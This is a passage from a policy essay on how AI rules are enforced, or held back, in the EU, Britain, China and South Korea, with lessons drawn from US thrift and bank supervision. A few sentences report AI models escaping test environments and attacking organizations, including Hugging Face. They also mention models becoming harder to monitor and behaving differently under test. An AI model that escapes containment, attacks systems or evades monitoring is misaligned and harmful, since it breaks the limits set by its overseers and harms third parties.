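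The turbine case may provide better evidence, because a court will decide it under a law that existed before xAI was founded. If Brown finds a violation but imposes a small penalty and leaves the turbines running, other developers will learn that building first and seeking permits later can be worthwhile. An order to shut down the turbines would discourage this, provided it survived an appeal backed by both the company and the government.

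## AI enforcement in Europe, Britain, China and South Korea

Unlike the United States, the European Union and South Korea passed general AI laws and then delayed penalties for a set period, so outsiders can check whether the delay ended on schedule. Britain has promised a law for the most powerful models but has not passed one. China has detailed rules on AI-generated content but few binding rules on other dangers.

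| | Who promotes AI | Who enforces the rules | What the government put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | European Commission, including its AI Office | AI Office for general-purpose models, mainly national authorities for other AI | Penalties for general-purpose models, and later the duties for high-risk systems |
| Britain | Science and technology department | Existing regulators, many of which must consider growth | An AI statute |
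| China | State Council, with the planning and industry ministries | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | A general AI law |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | The same ministry | Fines and most investigations |

### The European Union's two delays

The EU's AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties start in stages. It regulates AI systems according to their use, as well as general-purpose models, the large models that underlie chatbots and many other products. Since August 2, 2025, developers of these models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

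For the first year, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not investigate or fine these developers. The law itself set this year aside for adjustment, 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Mätzler recalls supervision in that period as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, so this account reflects the companies' experience of the regulator.

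Developers have a duty to publish summaries of their training data, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many had published only sketchy ones, or none, during the year. The simple model of deterrence predicts this when the chance of punishment is zero. But some of them may have broken no rule, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

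The second delay concerns high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. The rules for these systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, ruled out any pause or grace period, but four months later the Commission proposed delaying the rules.

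Parliament and the member states agreed. The duties now start on December 2, 2027, for most high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have started.

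The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late, as were the national bodies meant to supervise companies and organize the checks on their systems.

The missing standards are a good reason for delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without one, it has to work out for itself how accurate or robust a system must be. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organizations to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. If the duties had taken effect anyway, officials might have had to overlook many breaches.

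The missing national bodies are a weaker reason, because governments caused that problem. Each of the 27 member states had to name its authorities and a single contact point by August 2, 2025. By March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points had only eight entries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service. Denmark had still not named a national supervisor on August 6, 2026, four days after enforcement began, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

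The Commission had warned in its guidance *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* that it might start infringement proceedings against states that missed the deadline. Kelemen and Pavone had found the Commission reluctant to bring such proceedings well before the AI Act. A year after the deadline, the Commission was still reminding states that enforcement depended on properly designated and adequately resourced authorities. The Council, which represents the same governments, then approved an amendment that cited their lateness as a reason to give companies more time.

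Companies that had prepared for August 2026 paid for compliance earlier than they needed to, while those that had waited saved money. Both have some reason to doubt the new dates. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as a final limit, but Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed. Fixed dates make planning easier. If the standards are late again, however, legislators will have to choose, as in 2026, between postponing the duties and applying them without standards.

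The amendment also strengthened regulation in some respects. It banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, with the ban taking effect on December 2, 2026. It also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own model. The office therefore supervises ChatGPT as well as the model behind it, without waiting for a national authority.

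### Europe's first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, as planned. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to correct a problem or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Procedural rules for testing models and imposing fines followed on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

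Few staff are available to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. A Commission official gave slightly different figures to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*: 38 people in the AI safety team, 34 in regulation and compliance, and 145 in the whole office. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

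On August 24 the office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Most of the questions concerned copyright. The office approached developers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored its informal inquiries.

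Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that not every developer received a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. A company that fails to answer can expect a second request and then a fine.

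The office faced two harder cases that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

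On September 11, Regnier told reporters that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The recall threat was new, but the claim of full enforcement was too broad because the Act's high-risk duties had been postponed less than seven weeks earlier.

In October Virkkunen revealed that the AI Office had sent requests about the two incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of how far the rules reach. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) recounted that the Commission followed up in November by asking both companies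 how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced a fine against any developer of a general-purpose model.

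This is a quick start for a new regulator, certainly compared with Ireland's handling of data-protection complaints. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. By early December the office had asked questions three times and, as far as the public record shows, had not used its stronger powers. It had to gather evidence first, so four months without a penalty are not a sign of forbearance.

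The office may also lack the legal power to punish these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing inside the companies. Some people familiar with the case think they could still count as a failure to assess risks properly, but legal experts questioned that view in October. If the Commission drops the cases for this reason, the fault will lie with the law. Other developers will learn more about its willingness to punish if it finds a breach but imposes no penalty.

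Another weakness is that the office often has to rely on what companies tell it. An open letter to EU leaders, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. It asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. In the deterrence model, a firm may expect punishment for any breach the office finds but think the office is unlikely to find one.

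### An office that supports European AI and polices it

The AI Office is responsible for both enforcing the AI Act and promoting the AI industry. The Commission's overview page *AI Act* presents the Act as part of a package that includes the AI Continent Action Plan and AI Factories, which give European developers access to supercomputers. The package's aims include more investment in AI and wider use of it. About half the office's staff work outside the two teams that deal with compliance and safety, although not all of them promote the industry.

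Some officials also work on both promoting and overseeing AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, supports work on "innovation and adoption, as well as model testing and evaluation." Virkkunen is responsible for both Europe's technological competitiveness and the enforcement of the act. The office is part of a Commission department, so it lacks the legal independence of a data-protection authority.

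The AI Office's conflict between supporting and policing companies is narrower than the one at America's Atomic Energy Commission. Carrigan found that agencies do worse when they must support and restrain the same firms. The AI Office mainly supports European companies, while American companies make most of the frontier models it polices. The French developer Mistral is the main exception. The office's promotional work might make it lenient toward Mistral and strict toward foreign rivals.

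Pressure on the Commission to go easy on American companies comes from outside the EU. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. The Commission then has to weigh the safety gain from a penalty against the risk of trade retaliation. This is another form of time inconsistency, because the Commission has a reason not to carry out its threat to punish even though the industry belongs to another country.

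So far the office has not clearly favored anyone. It questioned companies on three continents and singled out two American firms only after their models had attacked other organizations. A comparable breach by a European developer would be a better test of its impartiality.

### Britain: growth as a legal duty

In Britain, section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 requires dozens of regulators across industries to consider "the desirability of promoting economic growth" and to act only when action is needed and proportionate. The duty took effect in 2017, and in 2024 the government extended it to the energy, water and communications regulators.

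This duty is weaker than the mandates of the Atomic Energy Commission or the early FAA. A regulator must take growth into account but need not promote any industry, and under the government's guidance the duty does not excuse companies that break the law. It does give companies another argument against a penalty. Ministers can also use it to criticize regulators, and have done so more forcefully than its wording suggests.

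In October 2024 Prime Minister Keir Starmer told investors that he wanted every regulator, especially the competition authorities, to take growth as seriously as the investors did. On Christmas Eve, ministers asked the main regulators for ideas to increase growth. In January 2025 the government replaced Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, because it was unhappy with the authority's contribution. The interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business. In May the government issued a formal "strategic steer" asking the authority to put growth and investment at the center of its work.

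Six weeks after Bokkerink left, the authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, ending an inquiry it had begun in December 2023. It had reached a similar conclusion about Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in September 2024, before Starmer's speech, which makes the timing look less suspicious. In October 2025 it also used new powers to designate Google's search business, including its AI summaries, for special conduct rules, but it left out the Gemini assistant for the time being.

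The pressure therefore didn't stop the authority from acting against a large technology company. It may have affected which cases the authority chose or how quickly it dropped them, but such effects are hard to see from outside. The dismissal was public, so other regulators could infer that their own jobs might be at risk.

Britain has mostly put off making AI safety rules. In 2023 a Conservative government asked existing regulators to apply non-binding principles to AI. Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation but cannot block a release.

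In October 2025 the British government proposed supervised trials instead of a statute. In its "AI Growth Lab," officials would suspend or adjust particular rules for a limited time while a company tested a product under a license. The government promised to protect consumer rights, safety, fundamental rights, workers and intellectual property. A company that broke its license terms would have to stop the test and might be fined.

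This is the formal kind of forbearance that Deacon defends, with an end date and published conditions. It suits a hospital that wants to try a diagnostic tool. It does little about the dangers of frontier models, because Britain has no statute on such models to suspend. A trial can also gain supporters who want to make the temporary rule permanent.

Britain, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, still had no AI statute in early December 2026. The 2024 promise carried no date, so the government has not missed a deadline. Existing regulators can act where older laws apply. In January 2026, for example, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people. But no comparable law covers a developer that skips a test for dangerous capabilities.

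### China: leniency, crackdown and leniency again

In the 2024 book *High Wire*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explained why China's government can tolerate an industry for years and then suddenly stop. Power is concentrated at the top, and officials' careers depend on following the leadership's priorities. While leaders want growth, agencies hold back on enforcement, and news of the harm the industry causes reaches the top slowly.

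Once leaders decide that the harm is serious, the agencies compete to show their zeal and go further than the leaders intended. Investors become alarmed and growth suffers. The leaders then signal support for the industry again, and the agencies ease enforcement.

Chinese internet platforms went through each of these stages. China's antimonopoly law has required companies to report large mergers since 2008, but regulators let internet companies complete many deals without reporting them. In November 2020 the authorities halted a share sale worth at least $34 billion by the payments company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized financial regulators. The next month they fined three companies, including Ant's affiliate Alibaba, over old unreported deals.

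The maximum fine for each of those deals was 500,000 yuan (about $76,000). Later penalties were much larger. Alibaba paid 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in April 2021 for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. The ride-hailing company Didi paid 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in July 2022 for mishandling data.

By then China had begun to ease its crackdown on the platforms. In April 2022, with the economy weakening, the Communist Party's leaders promised to support the platforms' healthy development. In January 2023 Didi was allowed to sign up new users again after an 18-month ban. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

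The sequence fits Zhang's account well, but Zhang developed the account partly from this episode, so the episode is not an independent test of it. The leadership may also have acted for reasons other than consumer harm, including resentment of Ma and concern about Didi's listing in New York.

The episode is evidence against the idea that long leniency makes later enforcement impossible. After 12 years of weak merger control, the state imposed its largest antitrust fine, and Alibaba changed its practices. A government that faces few checks from courts can quickly make companies fear enforcement again. But the law was much the same before, during and after the crackdown, so companies learned to watch the leadership's mood.

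In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang argued that China's AI rules protect the public very little and mainly signal support for the industry. The state planning commission, which promotes the industry, co-issued the 2023 rules on generative AI. Those rules cover only services offered to the public, not models that companies develop and use internally. The government had intended to submit a general AI law to the legislature but dropped it from its 2025 plan.

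On this view, AI is in the lenient stage, and Zhang warned that the delay in regulation could lead to accidents. Developers have not yet faced anything like the campaign of 2020 to 2022. This is consistent with the theory, but also with a government that simply prefers light regulation.

China enforces its content rules strictly, which is an objection to calling it lenient. A company must register a public chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration before launch, and 346 services had done so by March 2025. A technical standard lists 31 risks, beginning with threats to "core socialist values," and under it a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, the administration reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 items. Since September 2025, services have also had to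 label AI-generated content.

China's rules against other dangers are much weaker. Seventeen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and the national framework that discusses loss of control is also voluntary. CAISI found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's model, which is consistent with this difference, although its tests do not show how the model would perform inside a filtered Chinese service.

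The objection is largely right, and it changes how China's policy should be described. The state is strict with AI companies about speech that could threaten the party and lenient only about risks that matter less to it politically. Holland treats this kind of selectivity as evidence that a government could enforce more if it wished. In most cases, though, the safety duties don't exist, so officials have no breaches to overlook.

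China's AI regulation has begun to extend beyond political content. An amended cybersecurity law has called for stronger monitoring of AI risks since January 2026. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions that would require a person to take over when a user threatened suicide. Neither measure would require a developer to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks.

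### South Korea: one ministry, and no fines for at least a year

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, label its output and manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power have additional safety duties.

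The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the law and leads South Korea's effort to become one of the world's top three AI powers. It has been running a competition to build a national AI model, and it gives the chosen companies computing power and other support. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, previously led LG's AI research arm, which won a place in the competition. The ministry has a fuller dual mandate than the AI Office because it supports some of the companies it must regulate.

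The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year, ending no earlier than January 22, 2027, during which it would impose no fines. It would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights, and it promised to provide guidance and advice. The ministry can extend the period without asking the legislature.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. That is too small to deter a large developer even if the ministry caught and punished every breach, so postponing the fine changes little for such a company. The ministry can also order a company to stop or correct a violation. Whether it gives such an order to a national champion would be a serious test of its resolve.

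Six months after South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, support for the industry was advancing faster than enforcement. Amendments in force since July 21 direct public bodies to consider AI products first when buying. Companies were still unsure how to tell whether a system was "high-impact," according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). This is a poor result halfway through the grace period, which was introduced in large part to clear up such doubts.

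In August the South Korean government announced national AI ethics principles, which experts described as a declaration of values without legal force (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*). In October the cloud company AWS, which benefits from light enforcement, praised the Korean AI law as a reference for other countries. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reported the praise and highlighted the law's emphasis on guidance over punishment in the first year.

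### Have any of the waiting periods ended on time?

Two grace periods have ended, both in the EU. The one-year period for general-purpose models ended on August 2, 2026, and the AI Office sent its first requests 22 days later. A shorter period gave companies with AI systems already on the market until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to the content those systems generate. It ended too recently to show whether companies complied.

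The Commission's powers took effect on schedule, although it was under pressure from Washington and had few staff. Legislators amending the AI Act that summer postponed the high-risk duties and could have postponed the Commission's powers too, but did not. This may be because developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice that told them how to comply, and a single office was ready to enforce the rules. The high-risk duties had no finished standards and, in most countries, no listed contact point.

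The EU postponed the high-risk duties, which had not yet begun, to December 2, 2027. Britain and China put off their laws without setting dates. The earliest decision is in South Korea, where the ministry will have to decide in January 2027 whether to start imposing fines on an industry whose growth it also funds.

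## Measures meant to make regulators keep their word

South Korea's ministry can keep extending its grace period without asking the legislature. American supervisors of savings-and-loan associations had similar freedom in the 1980s, and economists have since estimated what their leniency cost.

Thrifts took short-term deposits and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply after 1979, they had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and many became insolvent. Supervisors could have closed these thrifts or made the owners put in more money. Instead, they cut the required capital, the owners' cushion against losses, from 5 percent of assets to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982. They also loosened the accounting rules, which made weak thrifts look stronger.

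DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, give three reasons why this appealed to officials. They had careers and political patrons to protect, they hoped interest rates would fall, and the fund that insured thrift deposits could not afford to close so many thrifts. In 1980 the fund had $6 billion and 34 employees, while dealing with all its insolvent thrifts would have cost more than $25 billion, according to Hundtofte (2017), in *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?*

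DeGennaro and Thomson followed 952 thrifts that fell short of the capital standards at the end of 1979 and survived 1980 without closing or merging. They estimated that closing them in 1980 would have cost about $8.4 billion. By July 1992 the authorities had directly closed 361 of them, at a cost of $20.3 billion after discounting to 1980. The $8.4 billion estimate depends on how one values old mortgages, but even under the most pessimistic assumptions, the thrifts' combined shortfall in 1979 was $13.8 billion.

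The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 1991 that failing to close insolvent thrifts promptly had cost $66 billion, more than half of the $127 billion bill for 1,130 thrifts (American Banker, *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*). That estimate left out thrifts that became insolvent and then recovered, so it probably overstates what prompt closure would have saved. The whole cleanup from 1986 to 1995 cost $152.9 billion, including losses that prompt action would not have prevented, and taxpayers paid $123.8 billion of the total (Curry and Shibut, *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*).

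*How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab* (Kane and Yu, 1994) discusses work by Benston and Carhill, who found that many troubled thrifts had avoided excessive risks and concluded that taxpayers gained from waiting to close them. In Kane and Yu's data for 1986 to 1989, 747 insolvent thrifts recovered while 685 others became insolvent. On some assumptions, waiting from 1986 to 1987 saved money, but waiting until 1988 did not. The owners of the thrifts that recovered kept most of the gains, while the insurance fund bore the losses of those that failed. A short reprieve in return for a share of the owners' profits might have been a reasonable bet, but nothing obliged supervisors to end the reprieve.

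The leniency also affected thrifts and banks that did not need it. Hundtofte compared states where supervisors kept many weak lenders open with states where they did not. The comparison relied on old differences in states' rules for chartering thrifts, and these differences had no obvious connection to the economy of the 1980s. The more lenient states had a real-estate boom and then a worse bust, with real output falling by more than 3 percent once normal enforcement resumed. Healthier lenders near the insolvent ones also made riskier loans. This resembles the spread of disregard for rules that the belief theory predicts, but the healthier lenders may just have been competing with reckless neighbors.

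### Prompt corrective action

In April 1991 Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published *Bank Supervision: Prompt and Forceful Regulatory Actions Needed*. It concluded that supervisors should have taken stronger action in 37 of the 72 cases it reviewed. That December Congress passed a law requiring "prompt corrective action." The law sorts banks into five categories by their capital and prescribes harsher treatment as capital falls. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the thresholds that applied during the 2008 crisis, which included the following:

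| Category | Total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | Limits on some deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Stricter orders, which can include dismissing managers |
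| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Supervisors must generally close the bank within 90 days |

After 90 days, supervisors can take another course only if the bank's main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) both agree and explain in writing why it would cost the insurance fund less. The FDIC, which runs that fund and must deal with the losses, can therefore veto further delay. Congress replaced case-by-case judgment with a rule fixed in advance, which is Kydland and Prescott's remedy for time inconsistency.

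### How the rule performed in 2008 and 2023

From 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories. By the end of that period 270 had failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. Only 30 were still open with adequate capital and off the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 25 banks failed without first falling into any of the three categories.

For the banks that went through prompt corrective action, the median loss to the fund was 27.7 percent of their assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 that did not. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO found the rule was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is a weak test because the 25 banks were larger and relied on riskier funding. It also leaves out any banks the rule kept out of trouble. FDIC officials told GAO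 that banks often held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and regulators said the rule helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to wait.

Still, the FDIC lost much more in 2007–13 than it had in 1986–92, before the rule took full effect. The Richmond Fed suggests that the accounting behind the triggers may be one reason. A bank's capital falls only when the bank recognizes its losses, which can be long after its loans have gone bad. More than 80 percent of the banks that failed had been on a supervisor's watch list, on average for over a year.

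Cole and White estimated in *When time is not on our side* (2017) that delay in closing 433 banks between 2007 and 2014 cost up to $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the total cost of closing them. They used a stricter measure of capital that counts bad loans sooner. By that measure, the banks' capital became dangerously low 12 to 18 months before they closed, according to Florida Atlantic University, where Cole worked. The estimate benefits from hindsight, since Cole and White knew which banks had failed. It still suggests that leniency had moved from the decision to close a bank to the valuation of its loans, which the 1991 law controlled less tightly.

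Capital ratios were an even poorer guide to bank failures in 2023. At the end of 2022, the main capital ratio was 12 percent at Silicon Valley Bank's parent company and 10 percent at Signature Bank. Both banks failed the following March, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $22.5 billion. Supervisors had warned both banks since 2018 about their risk management and ability to meet withdrawals. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed. The FDIC took enforcement action against Signature the day before that bank failed.

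The 1991 law also covers management, earnings and the quality of loans, but in 1994 Congress gave supervisors wide discretion over that part. Supervisors rarely used it, though they applied the mandatory part of the law to hundreds of banks. Federal Reserve officials told GAO they had not used the discretionary part to step up action against a bank, and the FDIC had done so only three times since January 2018.

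In 2011, GAO urged supervisors to consider triggers based on something other than capital, but they decided not to recommend such triggers to Congress. FDIC officials worried that the next crisis might have different warning signs and that the public might see the triggers as limits on lending. In 2012, the Federal Reserve proposed a rule on early intervention at large banks, as another law required, but never finished it. Congress had not acted on GAO's advice by February 2026, and in August the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures, according to GAO.

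### What could serve as capital for AI?

The banking record suggests a design with three parts: a trigger the regulator cannot waive, measurement by someone other than the regulator or the company, and a consequence fixed in advance. Prompt corrective action is weakest on measurement, because banks report their own capital. In the simple model of deterrence, a fixed consequence raises q, the chance that the state punishes a breach it has detected, but doesn't raise p, the chance of detecting one.

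A trigger is harder to find for AI than for banks. Capital is an amount of money, and hundreds of bank failures let GAO test which warning signs were reliable. For example, a typical increase in bad loans raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8 to 7.8 percent. There are only a few developers of frontier models, and there is no comparable set of AI disasters from which to calculate a threshold. The most plausible candidates all have drawbacks:

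| Possible trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Fairly easy to count | Measures size, not danger, and better methods need less of it |
| Score on a test for dangerous abilities | Close to the harm that matters | Tests go out of date, and a model may behave differently under test |
| Serious incident | Hard to dispute once known | Comes late, like a fall in capital, and the company may be the only one to know |
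| Overdue safety duty | Has a clear date | A company can complete the task badly |

Commitments to enforce AI safety rules should probably start with missed deadlines, because identifying one does not require agreement on how dangerous a model is. The FDIC moved in this direction in August 2023, when it told examiners to consider stronger action if a bank had not corrected a serious problem by the end of an examination cycle. It planned to make such action the expected response. An AI law could stop a developer from releasing new models if the developer had not fixed a flaw within 60 days of an outside evaluator reporting it. Requiring drug companies to start confirmatory trials before accelerated approval follows similar reasoning.

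Any automatic rule will sometimes punish a company that poses little danger. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but also produces more of these false alarms. A false alarm at a strategic company would also put the government under pressure to override the rule. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to get help or extra time. A modest consequence, such as the FAA's long-lasting limit on Boeing's production of the 737 MAX, may therefore be more credible than a shutdown.

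### Other ways to limit leniency

Having separate agencies promote and regulate an industry removes one reason for leniency, but the breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission changed enforcement less than supporters of the breakup hoped. Separation is more useful if officials' budgets and careers also stop depending on the industry's growth.

Even less evidence supports relying only on a statute that puts safety first. Congress passed such a statute for the FAA in 1996, yet in 2007 an FAA supervisor let Southwest fly aircraft that had missed required checks. A statute has more force when it creates a specific duty that outsiders can enforce in court. In the Calvert Cliffs case, environmental groups used such a duty to make the Atomic Energy Commission rewrite its rules.

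Independent investigators are good at finding out what went wrong but cannot make anyone fix it. The NTSB recommended fire protection in aircraft cargo holds ten years before the FAA required it. GAO, which has a similar role in banking, warned in a 1991 report that a bank's capital usually falls only after its other problems appear, and this lag contributed to the losses of 2023. An AI investigator would still be useful. European officials learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. An investigator would need the legal power to demand records, and legislators could require regulators to respond publicly to its recommendations by a set date.

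Legislators often extend leniency past its original expiry date. Congress has extended the moratorium on passenger safety rules for spaceflight from eight years to 23, and the EU postponed its high-risk AI duties six days before the first of them were due to begin. But the EU's grace period for general-purpose models ended on time. Leniency is more likely to end on schedule if, as in that case, enforcement begins without another vote, an office is ready to carry it out, and companies know how to comply.

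The federal government's review of unreleased AI models is voluntary, and the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that such arrangements can take the place of binding law indefinitely. If the review simply expired, companies would face less oversight. A better law would require companies to submit models starting on a set date unless Congress voted otherwise.

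Of these measures, private lawsuits have the best record when the government opposes enforcement. In the xAI case, the judge ruled that the Justice Department could not end a pollution suit just because it preferred not to enforce the law. That suit had advantages that an AI safety case might lack. The Clean Air Act expressly allows such suits, a missing permit is easy to prove, and people living near the turbines breathe the pollution. If a developer skips a test for dangerous abilities, nobody may be able to show the concrete injury that federal courts require until the model causes harm. By then the damage could exceed what the company can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent. Plaintiffs may also choose cases that serve their own aims over those that would most improve safety.

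States can also enforce rules when the federal government will not, but they have their own reasons to be lenient. State attorneys general won a large settlement from Meta in August 2026. But Mississippi told xAI that its turbines needed no permit, and state bank examiners were more lenient than federal ones, especially when local unemployment was high. Additional enforcers are most useful when each can act alone, and can weaken enforcement if one lenient authority can delay the others, as Ireland did for several years in European privacy cases.

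### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the law's reasoning, which is that rules written too early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check.

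SB 53's definition of an incident soon proved too narrow. The law did not cover the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. As with the capital ratios at Silicon Valley Bank, the trigger missed a plainly serious event. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had previously opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it. The company may have changed its mind about the danger, or it may have expected tougher rules and wanted to help shape them.

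Compromises during the bill's passage also made violations harder to detect. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies. Late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify for whistleblower protection (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). An employee may be the only person willing to reveal that a company skipped a test, so narrowing the protection weakens one of the few checks on what developers disclose.

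California's penalties are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If the state detected and punished half of all violations, the expected penalty would be at most $500,000 per violation, far less than a serious safety program costs. Publicity and lawsuits under other laws may do more to deter a large developer. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

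In both states, penalties depend on whether the attorney general decides to bring a case, so SB 53 sets no automatic penalty. California's attorney general also serves a state that collects a lot of tax revenue from technology companies. Developers supply most of the information under SB 53. The law may still help lawmakers write a stronger one, because several years of incident reports could show which warning signs should trigger an automatic response.

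*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Illinois will soon require frontier model developers to hire outside auditors, and that California will approve and supervise organizations that verify AI risks. These measures address the gap in SB 53 by having someone other than the developer check the developer's claims. But an auditor who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. Boeing's authorized representatives faced a stronger version of this conflict, and many reported pressure or interference.

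California's approach could reduce the conflict if officials remove verifiers that are too lenient. That would still depend on the state's willingness to act, and removing one verifier might delay several developers' products. A state could make auditors more independent by assigning them to developers itself and paying them from a common fund. Their findings would also need to carry a fixed consequence, or they could accumulate uncorrected, as warnings did at Signature Bank.

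### An industry body or a new agency

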